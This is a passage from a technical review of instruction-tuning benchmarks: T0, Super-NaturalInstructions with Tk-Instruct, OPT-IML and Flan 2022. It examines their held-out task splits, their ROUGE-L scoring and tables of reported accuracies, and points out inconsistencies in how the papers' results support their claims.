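Holding out whole task families did not remove all overlap between T0's training and test tasks. T0 trained on Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset whose questions require working out what a pronoun or name refers to, even though coreference resolution was a held-out family. Sanh and colleagues acknowledge that question-answering datasets may contain entailment or coreference questions, and say that checking them all would be impractical.

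### What T0 gained, and where it lost to GPT-3

For each test dataset, Sanh and colleagues reported median accuracy across all the templates that ask for the original task. They did not pick the best template on labelled examples, since that would use information about the test task. The table gives this median for untuned T5, a version tuned with one template per dataset, and the full T0.

| Family | Dataset | Untuned T5 | Tuned, one template | T0 |
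|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | ANLI, round 1 | 32.9 | 40.1 | 44.7 |
| Inference | ANLI, round 2 | 32.9 | 38.2 | 39.4 |
| Inference | ANLI, round 3 | 33.8 | 39.3 | 42.4 |
| Inference | CB | 33.9 | 50.9 | 78.6 |
| Inference | RTE | 51.8 | 79.2 | 81.2 |
| Coreference | WSC | 57.7 | 56.3 | 64.4 |
| Coreference | Winogrande | 50.7 | 57.2 | 60.5 |
| Sentence completion | COPA | 55.0 | 87.5 | 90.8 |
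| Sentence completion | StoryCloze | 48.9 | 93.0 | 94.7 |
| Sentence completion | HellaSwag | 27.7 | 33.3 | 33.7 |
| Word sense | WiC | 50.2 | 54.9 | 57.2 |

The untuned T5 scores close to chance on nearly every dataset, so part of these gains comes from learning to respond to a template at all. The average gain was 29 points in sentence completion, 20 in inference, 8 in coreference and 7 in word sense. As with FLAN, gains also varied widely within families. In sentence completion, StoryCloze rose by 46 points and HellaSwag by 6.

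T0 equalled or beat every version of GPT-3 on nine of the eleven datasets, although the largest GPT-3 has about 16 times as many parameters. Five of the nine are inference datasets, with ANLI's three rounds counted separately. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to T0, because GPT-3's developers reported results for one template per dataset, and Sanh and colleagues think this was the best one the developers had found. When Sanh's team tested GPT-3 on RTE with ten templates, the published one scored 58.8%, compared with 63.5% in the original report. The other nine had a median of 53.0%, barely above chance.

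The two losses were on Winogrande and HellaSwag. Wei and colleagues had suggested that instructions add little when a task amounts to finishing a sentence, so Sanh and colleagues tested both datasets without instructions. Accuracy on HellaSwag rose from 33.7% to 57.9%, about level with FLAN. Accuracy on Winogrande hardly changed, at 62.2%, so the suggestion explains only the HellaSwag loss.

Training on more templates per dataset helped T0, though it had not helped FLAN. Going from one template to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on eight of the eleven datasets and narrowed the spread between templates on seven. Adding templates that reverse the task, such as writing a question for a given answer, brought the average to 8.0 and narrowed the spread again on eight datasets. The median rose on nine datasets according to the paper's text, but on eight according to its full results. The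 three where it fell are all of the sentence-completion datasets. Sanh and colleagues suspect that P3's templates helped because they vary more in length and style than FLAN's.

The T0 paper reports a less convincing result for adding datasets. T0+ adds the GPT-3 test datasets to the training mixture, which grows from 39 datasets to 49, and T0++ adds most of SuperGLUE, for a total of 55. According to the text, the median rose on all five inference test sets when the mixture grew to 49. In the full results, however, RTE fell from 81.2% to 65.0%, CB from 78.6% to 71.4%, and ANLI's third round by about a point. All five then rose with T0++, RTE to 84.8%. Adding ten datasets from outside the inference family apparently lowered RTE by 16 points, and adding six more reversed the drop, so a single held-out score depends heavily on what else is in the mixture.

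Model size also affected the results. A 3-billion-parameter T0 improved on the untuned T5 in most cases, whereas tuning made the small FLAN models worse. But this T0 model scored between 33.3% and 33.7% on the three rounds of ANLI, where random guessing would score 33.3%.

A further test used 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of unusual tasks that researchers contributed to probe language models. T0 beat the untuned T5 on all 14, by margins ranging from half a point on StrategyQA to 37 points on a task about combining concepts. Training on more datasets did not always help here either. On logical deduction, T0 scored 55.4%, T0+ 44.2% and T0++ 43.6%.

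### Super-NaturalInstructions: 1,616 tasks in 76 categories

*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) has many more tasks and describes each one much more fully. Its 88 contributors supplied 1,616 tasks in 55 languages. Each task has a definition, worked examples of good answers, and examples of bad answers with an explanation of what is wrong. The definitions average 57 words, against 8 for FLAN's instructions. The definition for RTE explains what it means for one sentence to entail another and asks for "1" or "0".

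A task in Super-NaturalInstructions is narrower than a dataset. The inference dataset MNLI supplies four entailment tasks, and ANLI supplies three. The benchmark's 1,616 tasks are therefore not comparable with FLAN's 62 datasets.

Wang and colleagues held out 12 of the 76 categories by hand. The English test set has 119 tasks, spread very unevenly. Gupta, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction Tuned Models are Quick Learners*, give the breakdown:

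| Held-out category | English test tasks | Share of the 119 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Textual entailment | 24 | 20.2 |
| Writing titles | 18 | 15.1 |
| Coreference | 14 | 11.8 |
| Answerability (can the passage answer the question?) | 13 | 10.9 |
| Rewriting questions | 11 | 9.2 |
| Turning data into text | 9 | 7.6 |
| Word analogies | 8 | 6.7 |
| Recognising dialogue acts | 7 | 5.9 |
| Telling cause from effect | 7 | 5.9 |
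| Tagging with keywords | 5 | 4.2 |
| Extracting overlaps | 2 | 1.7 |
| Correcting grammar | 1 | 0.8 |

The test uses at most 100 examples per task, so each task carries about the same weight in the overall score. Entailment therefore accounts for a fifth of that score and grammar correction for less than a hundredth. COPA is classed as commonsense reasoning in FLAN, sentence completion in T0, and cause–effect classification here.

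Wang and colleagues removed a task from training if it came from the same dataset as any test task, which left 757 training tasks for the English test. This rule also excludes tasks from other families. SQuAD 2.0 is the source of a test task on answerability, so its reading-comprehension questions cannot be in training. QQP is the source of a question-rewriting test task, so its paraphrase data is excluded too. Paraphrase tasks from other sources can stay in training, because paraphrase detection is not among the twelve held-out categories and the split has no rule about neighbouring families.

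### ROUGE-L as a common metric

Answers to the test tasks range from one-word labels to whole sentences, and Wang and colleagues let the model write its answer freely instead of choosing among options. They argue this is more realistic, because a user with a new task would not supply a list of candidate answers for the model to rank. To score all the tasks on one scale, they used ROUGE-L, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

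On a classification task, ROUGE-L equals exact match as long as the model answers with the bare label, but it can mislead otherwise. If the reference is "yes" and the model writes "yes it is", one of the three words matches and the whole reference is covered, so the F1 is 50. Writing "yes or no" also scores 50, whichever answer is right. On a task with three one-word labels, a model that listed all three would score 50 on every example, while random guessing averages 33.

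*Concept-aware Data Construction Improves In-context Learning of Language Models* (2024) reports that a small version of Tk-Instruct, the model that Wang and colleagues trained, answered "yes or no" to prompts that asked for a yes-or-no answer. This happened in a large portion of the tasks, so the evaluation switched from ROUGE-L to exact match. The paper kept ROUGE-L for SuperGLUE, because Tk-Instruct wrote "Yes it is" where the reference was "Yes", and exact match would have penalised a correct answer.

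Wang and colleagues checked ROUGE-L in two ways. Its correlation with accuracy across the classification categories was 0.97. They also asked crowdworkers to compare model answers with the references on 60 tasks, and the resulting ranking of systems matched the ROUGE-L ranking almost perfectly. These results support using ROUGE-L to rank systems, but they don't show that a score of 60 means the same thing in every category. Wang and colleagues note that a model can score well in grammar correction and rewriting by copying its input.

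Gupta and colleagues show how much the score scales differ between types of task. They trained a separate 3-billion-parameter T5 on all the training examples for each test task. These models averaged 80.4 in both textual entailment and answerability, 74.4 in coreference, 71.1 in question rewriting, 52.8 in data to text and 48.4 in title generation. A score of 48 would therefore be as good as supervised training in title generation, but no better than guessing in a two-way entailment task.

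### Tk-Instruct on the held-out categories

Wang and colleagues made Tk-Instruct by tuning an 11-billion-parameter T5 on the 757 training tasks. Every prompt, in both training and testing, contains the task's definition and two worked examples. This test gives the model more help than FLAN's or T0's main test, since the model sees two correct answers.

| System | ROUGE-L, 119 English tasks |
|---|---|
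| Copying the input | 14.2 |
| Copying the answer of a worked example | 28.5 |
| Untuned T5, 11 billion | 30.2 |
| T0, 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct, 11 billion | 62.0 |
| T5 trained on the test tasks | 74.3 |

Tk-Instruct closes about 72% of the gap between the untuned T5 and a T5 trained on the test tasks. It also scores ten points higher than InstructGPT, OpenAI's model tuned on human feedback, though Wang and colleagues tested the OpenAI models on only 20 examples per task to save money.

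T0's score is surprisingly low. The model gained 29 points on RTE and 45 on CB when the test prompts resembled its training prompts, but with long definitions and free-text answers it scores two points above the untuned T5. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the style of the prompts. If they are right, T0 learned to handle new task families within one prompt style, and much of that ability did not carry over to another.

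Wang and colleagues report that Tk-Instruct outperforms the other systems in every held-out category, but they give the category scores only in a chart. Iyer and colleagues later retested Tk-Instruct on three of the categories, varying the number of worked examples.

| Category | No examples | Two examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual entailment | 55.0 | 64.1 | 62.3 |
| Coreference resolution | 32.3 | 62.3 | 57.1 |
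| Dialogue act recognition | 51.1 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| *Mean* | 46.1 | 65.3 | 58.4 |

With two examples, as in training, the model scores 64.1 on entailment, about 16 points below the much smaller T5 that Gupta and colleagues trained directly on the entailment tasks. Removing the examples lowers the score by 9 points on entailment and 30 on coreference. Adding three more also lowers every score, even though the extra examples only add information. The model seems to have become fitted to prompts with exactly two examples.

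A smaller experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained 3-billion-parameter versions on different kinds of prompt and tested each on every kind. The model trained on definitions alone scored 45.0 when tested on definitions. The model trained on two examples without a definition scored 49.3 on the same kind of prompt, but 22.4 when given only the definition. The model trained on a definition and two examples scored 54.3 when tested with both, and 42.1 when the examples were missing.

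Super-NaturalInstructions also varied the amount of training data. Scores rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of training tasks doubled. A T5 model with under a billion parameters trained on all 757 tasks scored 48.0, about the same as a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 128 tasks (48.4). Increasing the number of examples per task stopped helping after 64. Adding new tasks therefore improved generalisation to new categories far more than adding examples of existing tasks.

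Gupta and colleagues compared Tk-Instruct with an ordinary T5 after training both further on the test tasks. Textual entailment benefited most from the earlier instruction tuning, while question rewriting and title generation did worse with it. Because both models had trained on the test tasks, these scores measure how good a starting point Tk-Instruct is for further training, not how well it does on unseen tasks.

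### OPT-IML Bench: three levels in one evaluation

Iyer and colleagues merged Super-NaturalInstructions, FLAN, P3's successor PromptSource and five other collections into a set of 1,991 tasks. They used it to tune OPT, Meta's family of open models, at 30 and 175 billion parameters. They put 1,545 tasks in the training split, held out 87 for testing, and set aside another 35 for comparing ways of tuning.

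The same model is evaluated at all three levels, whereas FLAN trains a separate model for each family it tests. Textual entailment, for example, is held out entirely, while question answering supplies datasets for both training and testing.

To check for shared text, Iyer and colleagues flagged pairs of training and test tasks in which more than 1% of the test examples shared a run of 13 words with the training data. They inspected about 14,000 such pairs by hand before removing any task. They kept pairs that only shared a source, such as Wikipedia, if their labels were unrelated.

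The next table shows the 30-billion-parameter model's scores on the 35 development tasks, with the cap on examples per dataset that they later adopted. Most scores are ROUGE-L, but MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, uses accuracy.

| Level | Category | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family held out | Cause–effect | 63.5 | 62.5 |
| Family held out | Grammar correction | 86.1 | 87.5 |
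| Family held out | Stereotype detection | 58.9 | 82.3 |
| Family held out | Word analogy | 17.2 | 57.8 |
| Task held out, family seen | Question answering | 69.3 | 59.0 |
| Task held out, family seen | MMLU | 41.5 | 37.0 |
| Task held out, family seen | Toxicity detection | 60.0 | 70.0 |
| Task held out, family seen | Summarisation | 18.1 | not tested |
| Task seen | Question answering | 87.6 | 83.5 |
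| Task seen | Summarisation | 31.3 | not tested |
| Task seen | Dialogue | 16.1 | 15.8 |

Scores are not always lower on less familiar tasks. The model scores 86 on grammar correction, from a family it never trained on, and 16 on dialogue, which it did train on. Copying the faulty sentence gets most of the words right in grammar correction, whereas a good reply in a conversation may share few words with the reference. Only question answering and summarisation appear at two levels, and in both the seen tasks score higher, by 18 and 13 points. The datasets differ between levels, though, so some of the gap may come from their difficulty.

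### Tuning choices that helped one level and hurt another

Iyer and colleagues varied one aspect of the 30-billion-parameter model's tuning at a time and measured performance at all three levels after each change. Increasing the number of training tasks from 16 to 1,024 raised scores on held-out families and on new tasks from seen families, but not on seen tasks. Adding more categories also helped with zero-shot prompts, but tended to lower scores on unseen tasks when the prompts included five worked examples.

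The mix of collections involved a sharper trade-off. At their natural sizes, Super-NaturalInstructions would supply 71% of the training examples, PromptSource 18% and FLAN 5%. Iyer and colleagues chose a mixture with 25%, 45% and 20% respectively. With it, the zero-shot score on FLAN-style tasks from held-out families rose from 79.2 to 88.8. On Super-NaturalInstructions tasks from seen families it fell from 69.3 to 63.0, and the five-shot reasoning score fell from 23.4 to 13.1. The score on FLAN-style tasks seen in training barely changed (85.8 and 86.1). Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that someone who cared mostly about reasoning would have chosen a different mixture.

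Training with worked examples in the prompt produced the most uneven results. In one version that Iyer and colleagues tried, about a third of the training prompts contained examples. With five examples at test, scores rose in two families seen in training, from 66.9 to 72.8 on toxicity detection and from 58.0 to 64.9 on new question-answering tasks. Scores fell in the held-out families, from 55.9 to 41.2 on word analogy, from 79.9 to 69.1 on stereotype detection and from 18.3 to 5.2 on reasoning. The model had stopped producing answers in the required form, apparently because it had overfitted to the blank lines between examples. Changing the separator at test reversed much of the decline. Iyer and colleagues left this kind of training out of the final models.

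Dialogue data had a similar effect, even at 0.5% of the mixture. Zero-shot stereotype detection fell from 58.9 to 51.9 and word analogy from 17.2 to 10.4, while summarisation rose from 18.1 to 20.6. Iyer and colleagues examined the answers and found that the model had become worse at producing the exact word or phrase required. They warn against taking the drop in stereotype detection as evidence that the model is more biased. The same caution applies to family scores generally, since a model can have the skill a family tests and still score poorly because its answers take the wrong form.

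Scores improved nearly everywhere when problems with written-out reasoning made up 1% of the mixture. They rose from 12.2 to 31.6 on held-out reasoning tasks, and also improved on cause–effect, stereotype detection, toxicity and word analogy.

These comparisons used at most 250 examples per task, and scores in some categories fluctuated even when Iyer and colleagues changed only the cap on examples per dataset. Stereotype detection scores ranged from 47.9 to 60.2 with no clear pattern. Differences of a few points in a single category are therefore weak evidence.

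### The final models, family by family

Iyer and colleagues tested the finished models on four of FLAN's families, with FLAN's templates and no worked examples. The tuning data included no inference or coreference tasks, but it did include some reading comprehension and closed-book question answering. The means below come from their scores on the individual datasets, and the FLAN column uses the same datasets.

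| Family | OPT 30B | OPT-IML 30B | OPT 175B | OPT-IML 175B | FLAN 137B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (9 test sets) | 34.3 | 56.6 | 35.0 | 60.8 | 54.1 |
| Coreference (2) | 54.7 | 64.1 | 55.6 | 68.2 | 74.1 |
| Reading comprehension (2) | 53.9 | 74.4 | 56.5 | 80.3 | 78.8 |
| Closed-book question answering (2) | 30.8 | 63.5 | 35.2 | 70.9 | 70.6 |

Having the family in training does not seem to be decisive. Inference gained 26 points with no inference data in training, slightly more than reading comprehension, which was in training and gained 24. Closed-book question answering, also in training, had the largest gain, at 36 points for the bigger model, and coreference, which was held out, gained 13.

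These gains depend a great deal on how badly the untuned model did. OPT scored 8.9% on CB with FLAN's templates, far below what guessing would get. On StoryCloze, the 175-billion-parameter model went from 57.0% to 95.0% with PromptSource templates, but only from 82.9% to 83.3% with the carefully refined prompts that OPT's developers had taken from GPT-3. ARC-easy gained 41 points with FLAN's templates and 4 with OPT's own prompts. Iyer and colleagues conclude that for such tasks tuning mostly makes a model less dependent on a well-chosen prompt.

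On the three Super-NaturalInstructions categories, OPT-IML 175B had to write out its answers. With no worked examples, it scored 54.3 in textual entailment, 39.0 in coreference and 61.2 in dialogue act recognition, for a mean of 51.5 against 46.1 for Tk-Instruct. With two examples, Tk-Instruct led by 65.3 to 53.6. The larger OPT-IML varied less between the two prompts, while Tk-Instruct did much better with two examples, the format it was trained on.

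Among tasks seen in training, the clearest gain was on Spider, in which a model writes a database query for a question. Tuning raised the zero-shot score from 34.0 to 85.3 at 175 billion parameters and from 19.2 to 84.3 at 30 billion, so size hardly mattered once the model had trained on the task. On MultiWoZ, a held-out task in which the model tracks what a customer has asked for in a conversation, tuning lowered the five-shot score from 79.9 to 59.0 in the larger model and from 87.6 to 40.0 in the smaller one.

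### Is RTE unseen?

RTE appears in all four evaluations, and its own family was absent from tuning in each, so by the simplest definition it is always an unseen task. The evaluations differed in what else was left out of tuning and in what the model was given in the prompt.

| Model | Kept out along with inference | Given at test | RTE accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN, 137B | paraphrase detection | an instruction | 78.3 |
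| T0, 11B | coreference, sentence completion, word sense | an instruction | 80.8 |
| Tk-Instruct, 11B | eleven other categories, and all tasks from test datasets | a definition and two worked examples | no separate figure |
| OPT-IML, 175B | other held-out categories, and tasks that share text with the test | an instruction | 73.4 to 84.8 |

The first two scores are means over templates. The range for OPT-IML covers three sets of prompts, with the same model scoring 73.4% on the same dataset with PromptSource templates, 80.9% with FLAN's and 84.8% with the single prompt that OPT's developers used. That range is wider than the gap between FLAN and T0, so a ranking of the three models on RTE would depend on which prompts the test used.

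T0 had trained on three paraphrase datasets but not on sentence completion, while the reverse was true of FLAN. T0's 2.5-point lead might come from the paraphrase data, the more varied templates or T5's different pretraining, and no reported experiment separates these explanations.

The models had also seen some of RTE's text in pretraining. Sanh and colleagues searched T5's pretraining data and found matches for 5.2% of RTE's hypotheses, mostly short factual statements such as one naming the capital of France. A model could judge a few of these true without reading the premise. For ANLI, the researchers found matches for only 0.6% of the hypotheses they checked.

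Family labels also reflect the form of a task more than the skill it needs. Iyer and colleagues note that toxicity detection can be recast as entailment by asking whether a comment entails that its writer is being abusive. A model trained on toxicity labels would then count as having practised entailment only if the task were labelled as entailment.

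## Flan 2022, or Flan-v2: what its held-in and held-out scores measure

FLAN's successor, which Google calls Flan 2022 and many other researchers call Flan-v2, includes in its training data all the task families that Wei and colleagues held out one at a time, such as inference and reading comprehension. It merges the 2021 datasets with T0's, Super-NaturalInstructions and some new material, about 1,800 tasks in all. Chung and colleagues first used it in 2022 to tune the Flan-T5 models and the Flan-PaLM models, which start from Google's PaLM models of up to 540 billion parameters. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) then released the data and, in *The Flan Collection*, tested each part of the training recipe separately.

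The Flan 2022 papers report "held-in" and "held-out" scores. The held-in score covers new examples of tasks in the training mixture, and the held-out scores cover two outside benchmarks, parts of which closely resemble the training tasks. Because Flan 2022 trains on every FLAN task family, these scores don't compare familiar families with unfamiliar ones, as the 2021 scores did.

### What went into the collection

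*Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning* (Zhou, Du and colleagues, 2023) lists the number of tasks from each source. Longpre and colleagues give the training weights, or the share of training examples each source supplies.

| Source | Tasks | Share of tasks (%) | Training weight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan 2021, with new dialogue and program-synthesis tasks | 80 | 4 | 46 |
| T0's collection (P3), minus what Flan 2021 already had | 193 | 11 | 28 |
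| Super-NaturalInstructions | 1,554 | 85 | 25 |
| Chain-of-thought reasoning | 9 | under 1 | the remainder |

Program synthesis means writing code from a description. Chain-of-thought data trains a model to write out its reasoning along with the answer, for example on school maths problems.

Most of the roughly 1,800 tasks therefore come from one source, which splits datasets into narrow tasks and supplies only a quarter of the training examples. Reported totals also vary. Zhou and colleagues give 1,836 tasks, Longpre and colleagues give both 1,836 and 1,873, and *SMART* (Renduchintala, Bhatia and Ramakrishnan, 2024) gives 1,840 tasks and 17.6 million examples.

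Longpre and colleagues estimate that Flan 2022 includes 94% of the tasks in OPT-IML's collection. They suspect the two collections differ mainly in their templates and in how they mix prompts with and without worked examples.

### Prompts, inverted tasks and weights

FLAN and T0 were trained on prompts without worked examples, and Tk-Instruct on prompts that always had two. Flan 2022 mixes zero-shot prompts, few-shot prompts with two, three or five examples, and chain-of-thought prompts. Its templates also vary the position of the instruction, the separators between examples, and whether the answer options appear. This variety might prevent failures like the one Iyer and colleagues saw, where their model overfitted to the blank lines between examples. Longpre and colleagues repeatedly saw improvements from varying the prompts but ran no dedicated experiment to test the effect.

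They found that making just 5% of the training templates few-shot clearly improved zero-shot accuracy, and that adding 10% zero-shot data improved few-shot accuracy. The best mixtures had 10% to 90% few-shot templates. They had expected training for one kind of prompt to reduce accuracy on the other, especially in a small model.

Input inversion reverses a task, for instance by asking for the question that fits a given answer. Some templates in the three older collections already did this. Longpre and colleagues extended the method to the new dialogue, program-synthesis and reasoning data, adding three inverted examples for every ten ordinary ones. A dialogue template, for example, gives one turn of a conversation and asks for the turns before it. For the reasoning data, they used every arrangement of question, answer and explanation in which the model must produce at least one of the three.

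Mixture balancing sets how much of the training data comes from each source. Longpre and colleagues left out one source at a time to see which ones mattered, then chose the final weights using what they call "practitioner's intuition".

### The eight held-in datasets and the two held-out benchmarks

The held-in score is the macro average of accuracy on eight validation sets:

held-in = (BoolQ + ARC-easy + ARC-challenge + AI2 science + ANLI-1 + ANLI-2 + ANLI-3 + RTE) / 8

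AI2 science is a set of middle-school exam questions, and the ANLI terms are the dataset's three rounds. Half of the score comes from natural language inference and half from question answering. ANLI supplies three of the eight terms and ARC supplies two, so these two datasets make up five eighths of the score. Random guessing would score about 34.

In all eight tasks, the model chooses from a short list of answers. The average excludes paraphrase detection, translation, sentiment analysis and summarisation, which are in the training data, and closed-book question answering with free-text answers. It therefore leaves out the datasets whose scores changed most in the 2021 study, such as SQuAD v1, TriviaQA and ReCoRD, and includes BoolQ and ARC-easy, whose scores barely changed.

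The held-out benchmarks are MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 23 tasks on which PaLM did worse than the average human rater. Super-NaturalInstructions, which is part of the training data, included some MMLU tasks, so Longpre and colleagues removed them.

MMLU is therefore a held-out task, but in Iyer and colleagues' terms it comes from a familiar family. It consists of four-option exam questions without a passage, and Flan 2022 trains on ARC and AI2 science, which are also exam questions with options.

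BBH tasks vary more in how closely they resemble FLAN's twelve families. Navigate, in which the model tracks a position through a series of moves, has no obvious counterpart among them. Snarks, in which the model must recognise sarcasm, is closer to sentiment analysis. The BBH average combines tasks with different degrees of novelty.

FLAN's 2021 score of 78.3% on RTE therefore measures how well a model did natural language inference after training on other task families, while RTE's contribution to the Flan 2022 average measures how well the model handles new examples of a task it was trained on.

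### Reading the results column by column

Longpre and colleagues tuned a 3-billion-parameter T5 on the full mixture, on versions missing one component, and on each older collection separately. The reasoning column averages accuracy on five datasets where the model writes out its reasoning steps, and the last column gives accuracy on BBH with the same kind of prompt. The first table gives accuracy with zero-shot prompts.

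| Training data (zero-shot test) | Held-in | Reasoning | MMLU | BBH | BBH with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan 2022 | 73.8 | 35.8 | 50.3 | 26.2 | 33.9 |
| without chain-of-thought data | 73.3 | 28.8 | 47.5 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| without input inversion | 73.8 | 32.2 | 41.7 | 18.4 | 15.7 |
| without mixture balancing | 71.2 | 32.3 | 45.4 | 15.1 | 13.8 |
| without few-shot templates | 72.5 | 38.9 | 47.3 | 27.6 | 18.6 |
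| Flan 2021 only | 68.4 | 24.6 | 41.4 | 28.1 | 26.0 |
| P3 only | 70.5 | 25.6 | 46.1 | 26.0 | 23.4 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions only | 50.3 | 13.8 | 35.6 | 10.4 | 8.0 |

The second table gives the same models' accuracy when the prompt contains worked examples.

| Training data (few-shot test) | Held-in | Reasoning | MMLU | BBH | BBH with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan 2022 | 74.8 | 34.1 | 52.4 | 39.3 | 35.2 |
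| without chain-of-thought data | 73.2 | 24.6 | 46.9 | 30.0 | 12.0 |
| without input inversion | 74.1 | 23.5 | 41.2 | 24.2 | 13.0 |
| without mixture balancing | 73.1 | 30.5 | 45.8 | 24.3 | 15.4 |
| without few-shot templates | 62.2 | 28.6 | 38.7 | 30.8 | 23.3 |
| Flan 2021 only | 56.3 | 22.7 | 34.8 | 28.3 | 26.9 |
| P3 only | 62.8 | 25.6 | 34.1 | 30.8 | 26.1 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions only | 42.2 | 14.3 | 31.1 | 15.6 | 12.5 |

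Removing any one ingredient of the recipe lowers the zero-shot held-in score by at most 2.6 points, and removing input inversion does not lower it at all. A researcher who looked only at this score would conclude that inversion doesn't help. The source of the data matters much more, since the model tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions alone scores 50.3. In a blog post about the collection, Longpre and Roberts (2023) state that the older collections also contain the held-in tasks. If so, having a task in the training data is not enough to score well on it when the test prompts look different. That would fit the trouble T0 had with Super-NaturalInstructions' long definitions.

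Zero-shot accuracy on reasoning is an exception to the main claim about mixed prompts. It is 38.9 without few-shot templates, 3.1 points higher than with the full recipe. The paper's first abstract reported stronger performance "in all settings". The ICML version changed this to "equivalent or stronger", which still overstates this result.

Input inversion matters more than any of the other three ingredients on zero-shot MMLU. Removing it lowers the score from 50.3 to 41.7, about the same as training on Flan 2021 alone (41.4) and worse than training on P3 alone (46.1). Without the inverted examples, adding well over a thousand tasks to the 2021 collection barely raised the score on this test.

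Flan 2022's largest advertised lead is on few-shot MMLU, where it beats the next-best collection by 17.6 points. Much of that lead comes from the prompt format. The models tuned on Flan 2021 and P3 do worse when the prompt contains worked examples, with P3's score dropping from 46.1 to 34.1. The Flan 2022 model trained without few-shot templates also drops, from 47.3 to 38.7. If we use each collection's better score, zero-shot or few-shot, the lead shrinks to 6.3 points, which is still substantial.

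On zero-shot BBH, the model tuned on Flan 2021 beats the Flan 2022 model by 1.9 points (28.1 against 26.2), and P3 scores almost the same. This contradicts the paper's claim that Flan 2022 does better on every benchmark tested. With worked examples, Flan 2022 beats P3 by 8.5 points.

Neither table includes an untuned model, but Zhou and colleagues found that an untuned 3-billion-parameter T5 scored 27.4 on BBH with three examples in the prompt. The versions of Flan 2022 without inversion (24.2) or without balancing (24.3) scored lower, and the model tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions scored much lower (15.6). Differences between the two papers' set-ups may shift scores by a few points, but a 12-point gap suggests that tuning on Super-NaturalInstructions alone made the model worse at these tasks.

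The zero-shot scores for BBH with reasoning are the strangest. Removing any single ingredient cuts the score from 33.9 to between 13.8 and 18.6, while the much smaller Flan 2021 and P3 collections reach 26.0 and 23.4. It is hard to see why a mixture containing nearly all of both, plus reasoning data, should do so much worse than either. Answers in the wrong format could cause this, but the paper doesn't investigate that possibility.

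### Leaving out one source at a time

To choose the mixture weights, Longpre and colleagues started with an equally weighted mixture of all sources and removed one source at a time.

| Training mixture | Held-in | Reasoning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources, equal weights | 64.9 | 41.4 | 47.3 |
| without Flan 2021 | 55.3 | 38.6 | 45.7 |
| without the rest of P3 | 63.2 | 43.4 | 44.7 |
| without Super-NaturalInstructions | 65.9 | 42.2 | 46.8 |
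| without chain-of-thought data | 65.6 | 29.1 | 46.8 |
| without program synthesis | 66.9 | 42.3 | 46.8 |
| without dialogue | 65.4 | 40.3 | 47.1 |
| All sources, final weights | 66.4 | 40.1 | 48.1 |

Removing Flan 2021 lowers the held-in score by 9.6 points, by far the largest drop in that column. Most of the eight held-in datasets were in Flan 2021, so the drop comes largely from losing training data for the tested tasks themselves. Super-NaturalInstructions still supplies examples from ANLI and RTE, so the remaining score doesn't measure performance on unseen tasks alone.

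Removing Super-NaturalInstructions, which contains 85% of the tasks, lowers the MMLU score by half a point and raises the held-in score by one point. Longpre and colleagues note that Iyer and colleagues also found limited benefits from it on held-out tasks and attributed this to its unusual format.

Longpre and colleagues also write that chain-of-thought data helps in every evaluation setting. The results with single ingredients removed support this, except that the held-in score is slightly higher without chain-of-thought data (65.6 against 64.9). Removing it has a much larger effect on the reasoning tasks, where the score drops from 41.4 to 29.1.

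The two sets of results differ in another way that is hard to reconcile. In this table, removing the dialogue, program-synthesis or chain-of-thought source lowers MMLU by at most half a point. The inversion experiment lowered it by 8.6 points, yet the paper's appendix implies that this experiment removed only the inverted copies from these same sources. Mixture balancing adds 4.9 points on zero-shot MMLU in the earlier experiment but only 0.8 here. The mixtures and prompts may differ between the two experiments, so the 8.6 points are better read as the effect of inversion in one recipe than as a general estimate of its value.

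Neither experiment measures transfer between task families, because each source is a research team's collection that spans many kinds of task. For example, Flan 2021 and Super-NaturalInstructions both include entailment data, so no row shows what happens when a model trains without it.

### More tasks help MMLU after they stop helping the trained tasks

Longpre and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks, tuning five sizes of T5 on random subsets of 8, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 tasks and on the full collection. Every subset included the held-in tasks, so the held-in score measured how well a model still performed on tasks it had trained on as more were added.

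The held-in score peaked at around 200 tasks and then fell. For larger models, it peaked later and fell less. MMLU accuracy kept rising by roughly the same amount each time the number of tasks doubled. It was highest with the full collection for every model size except the smallest.

A practitioner who wants a model for a known set of tasks would therefore stop adding data long before one who wants good results on new exams. The experiment gives less evidence about how varied the tasks need to be. Super-NaturalInstructions supplies 85% of the tasks, so a random subset of 200 would contain about 170 from that source and only one or two from the chain-of-thought data. Longpre and colleagues warn against assuming that tasks beyond 1,800 would bring similar returns without attention to diversity and quality.

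Results for Flan-PaLM suggest that most of the benefit of adding tasks comes early. According to The Decoder's *Fine-tuning with instructions*, performance jumped between no tuning and tuning on 282 tasks, but improved little from there to 1,836. Renduchintala and colleagues found that the order in which tasks are added also matters. They kept the total number of training examples fixed and chose tasks from Flan 2022 by how well each represented the whole collection. Scores on held-out tests peaked after a few representative tasks and did not stay that high as more were added. With a fixed total, each added task leaves fewer examples for the others, so this result does not directly contradict the steady rise on MMLU.

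### Tuning now helps small models

In 2021, Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse on held-out task families. But Flan 2022 improved models of every size that Zhou and colleagues tested. The table gives scores before and after tuning. The prompts had five worked examples on MMLU, three on BBH and none on the held-in question-answering sets, which are BoolQ, ARC-easy, ARC-challenge and AI2 science.

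| Model | Parameters | MMLU | BBH | Held-in question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | 80 million | 26.7 → 28.7 | 26.7 → 29.1 | 33.8 → 40.9 |
| T5-Base | 250 million | 25.7 → 35.6 | 27.7 → 30.3 | 35.3 → 48.8 |
| T5-Large | 780 million | 25.1 → 44.7 | 27.7 → 34.7 | 36.4 → 64.6 |
| T5-XL | 3 billion | 25.3 → 50.3 | 27.4 → 40.2 | 38.2 → 74.1 |
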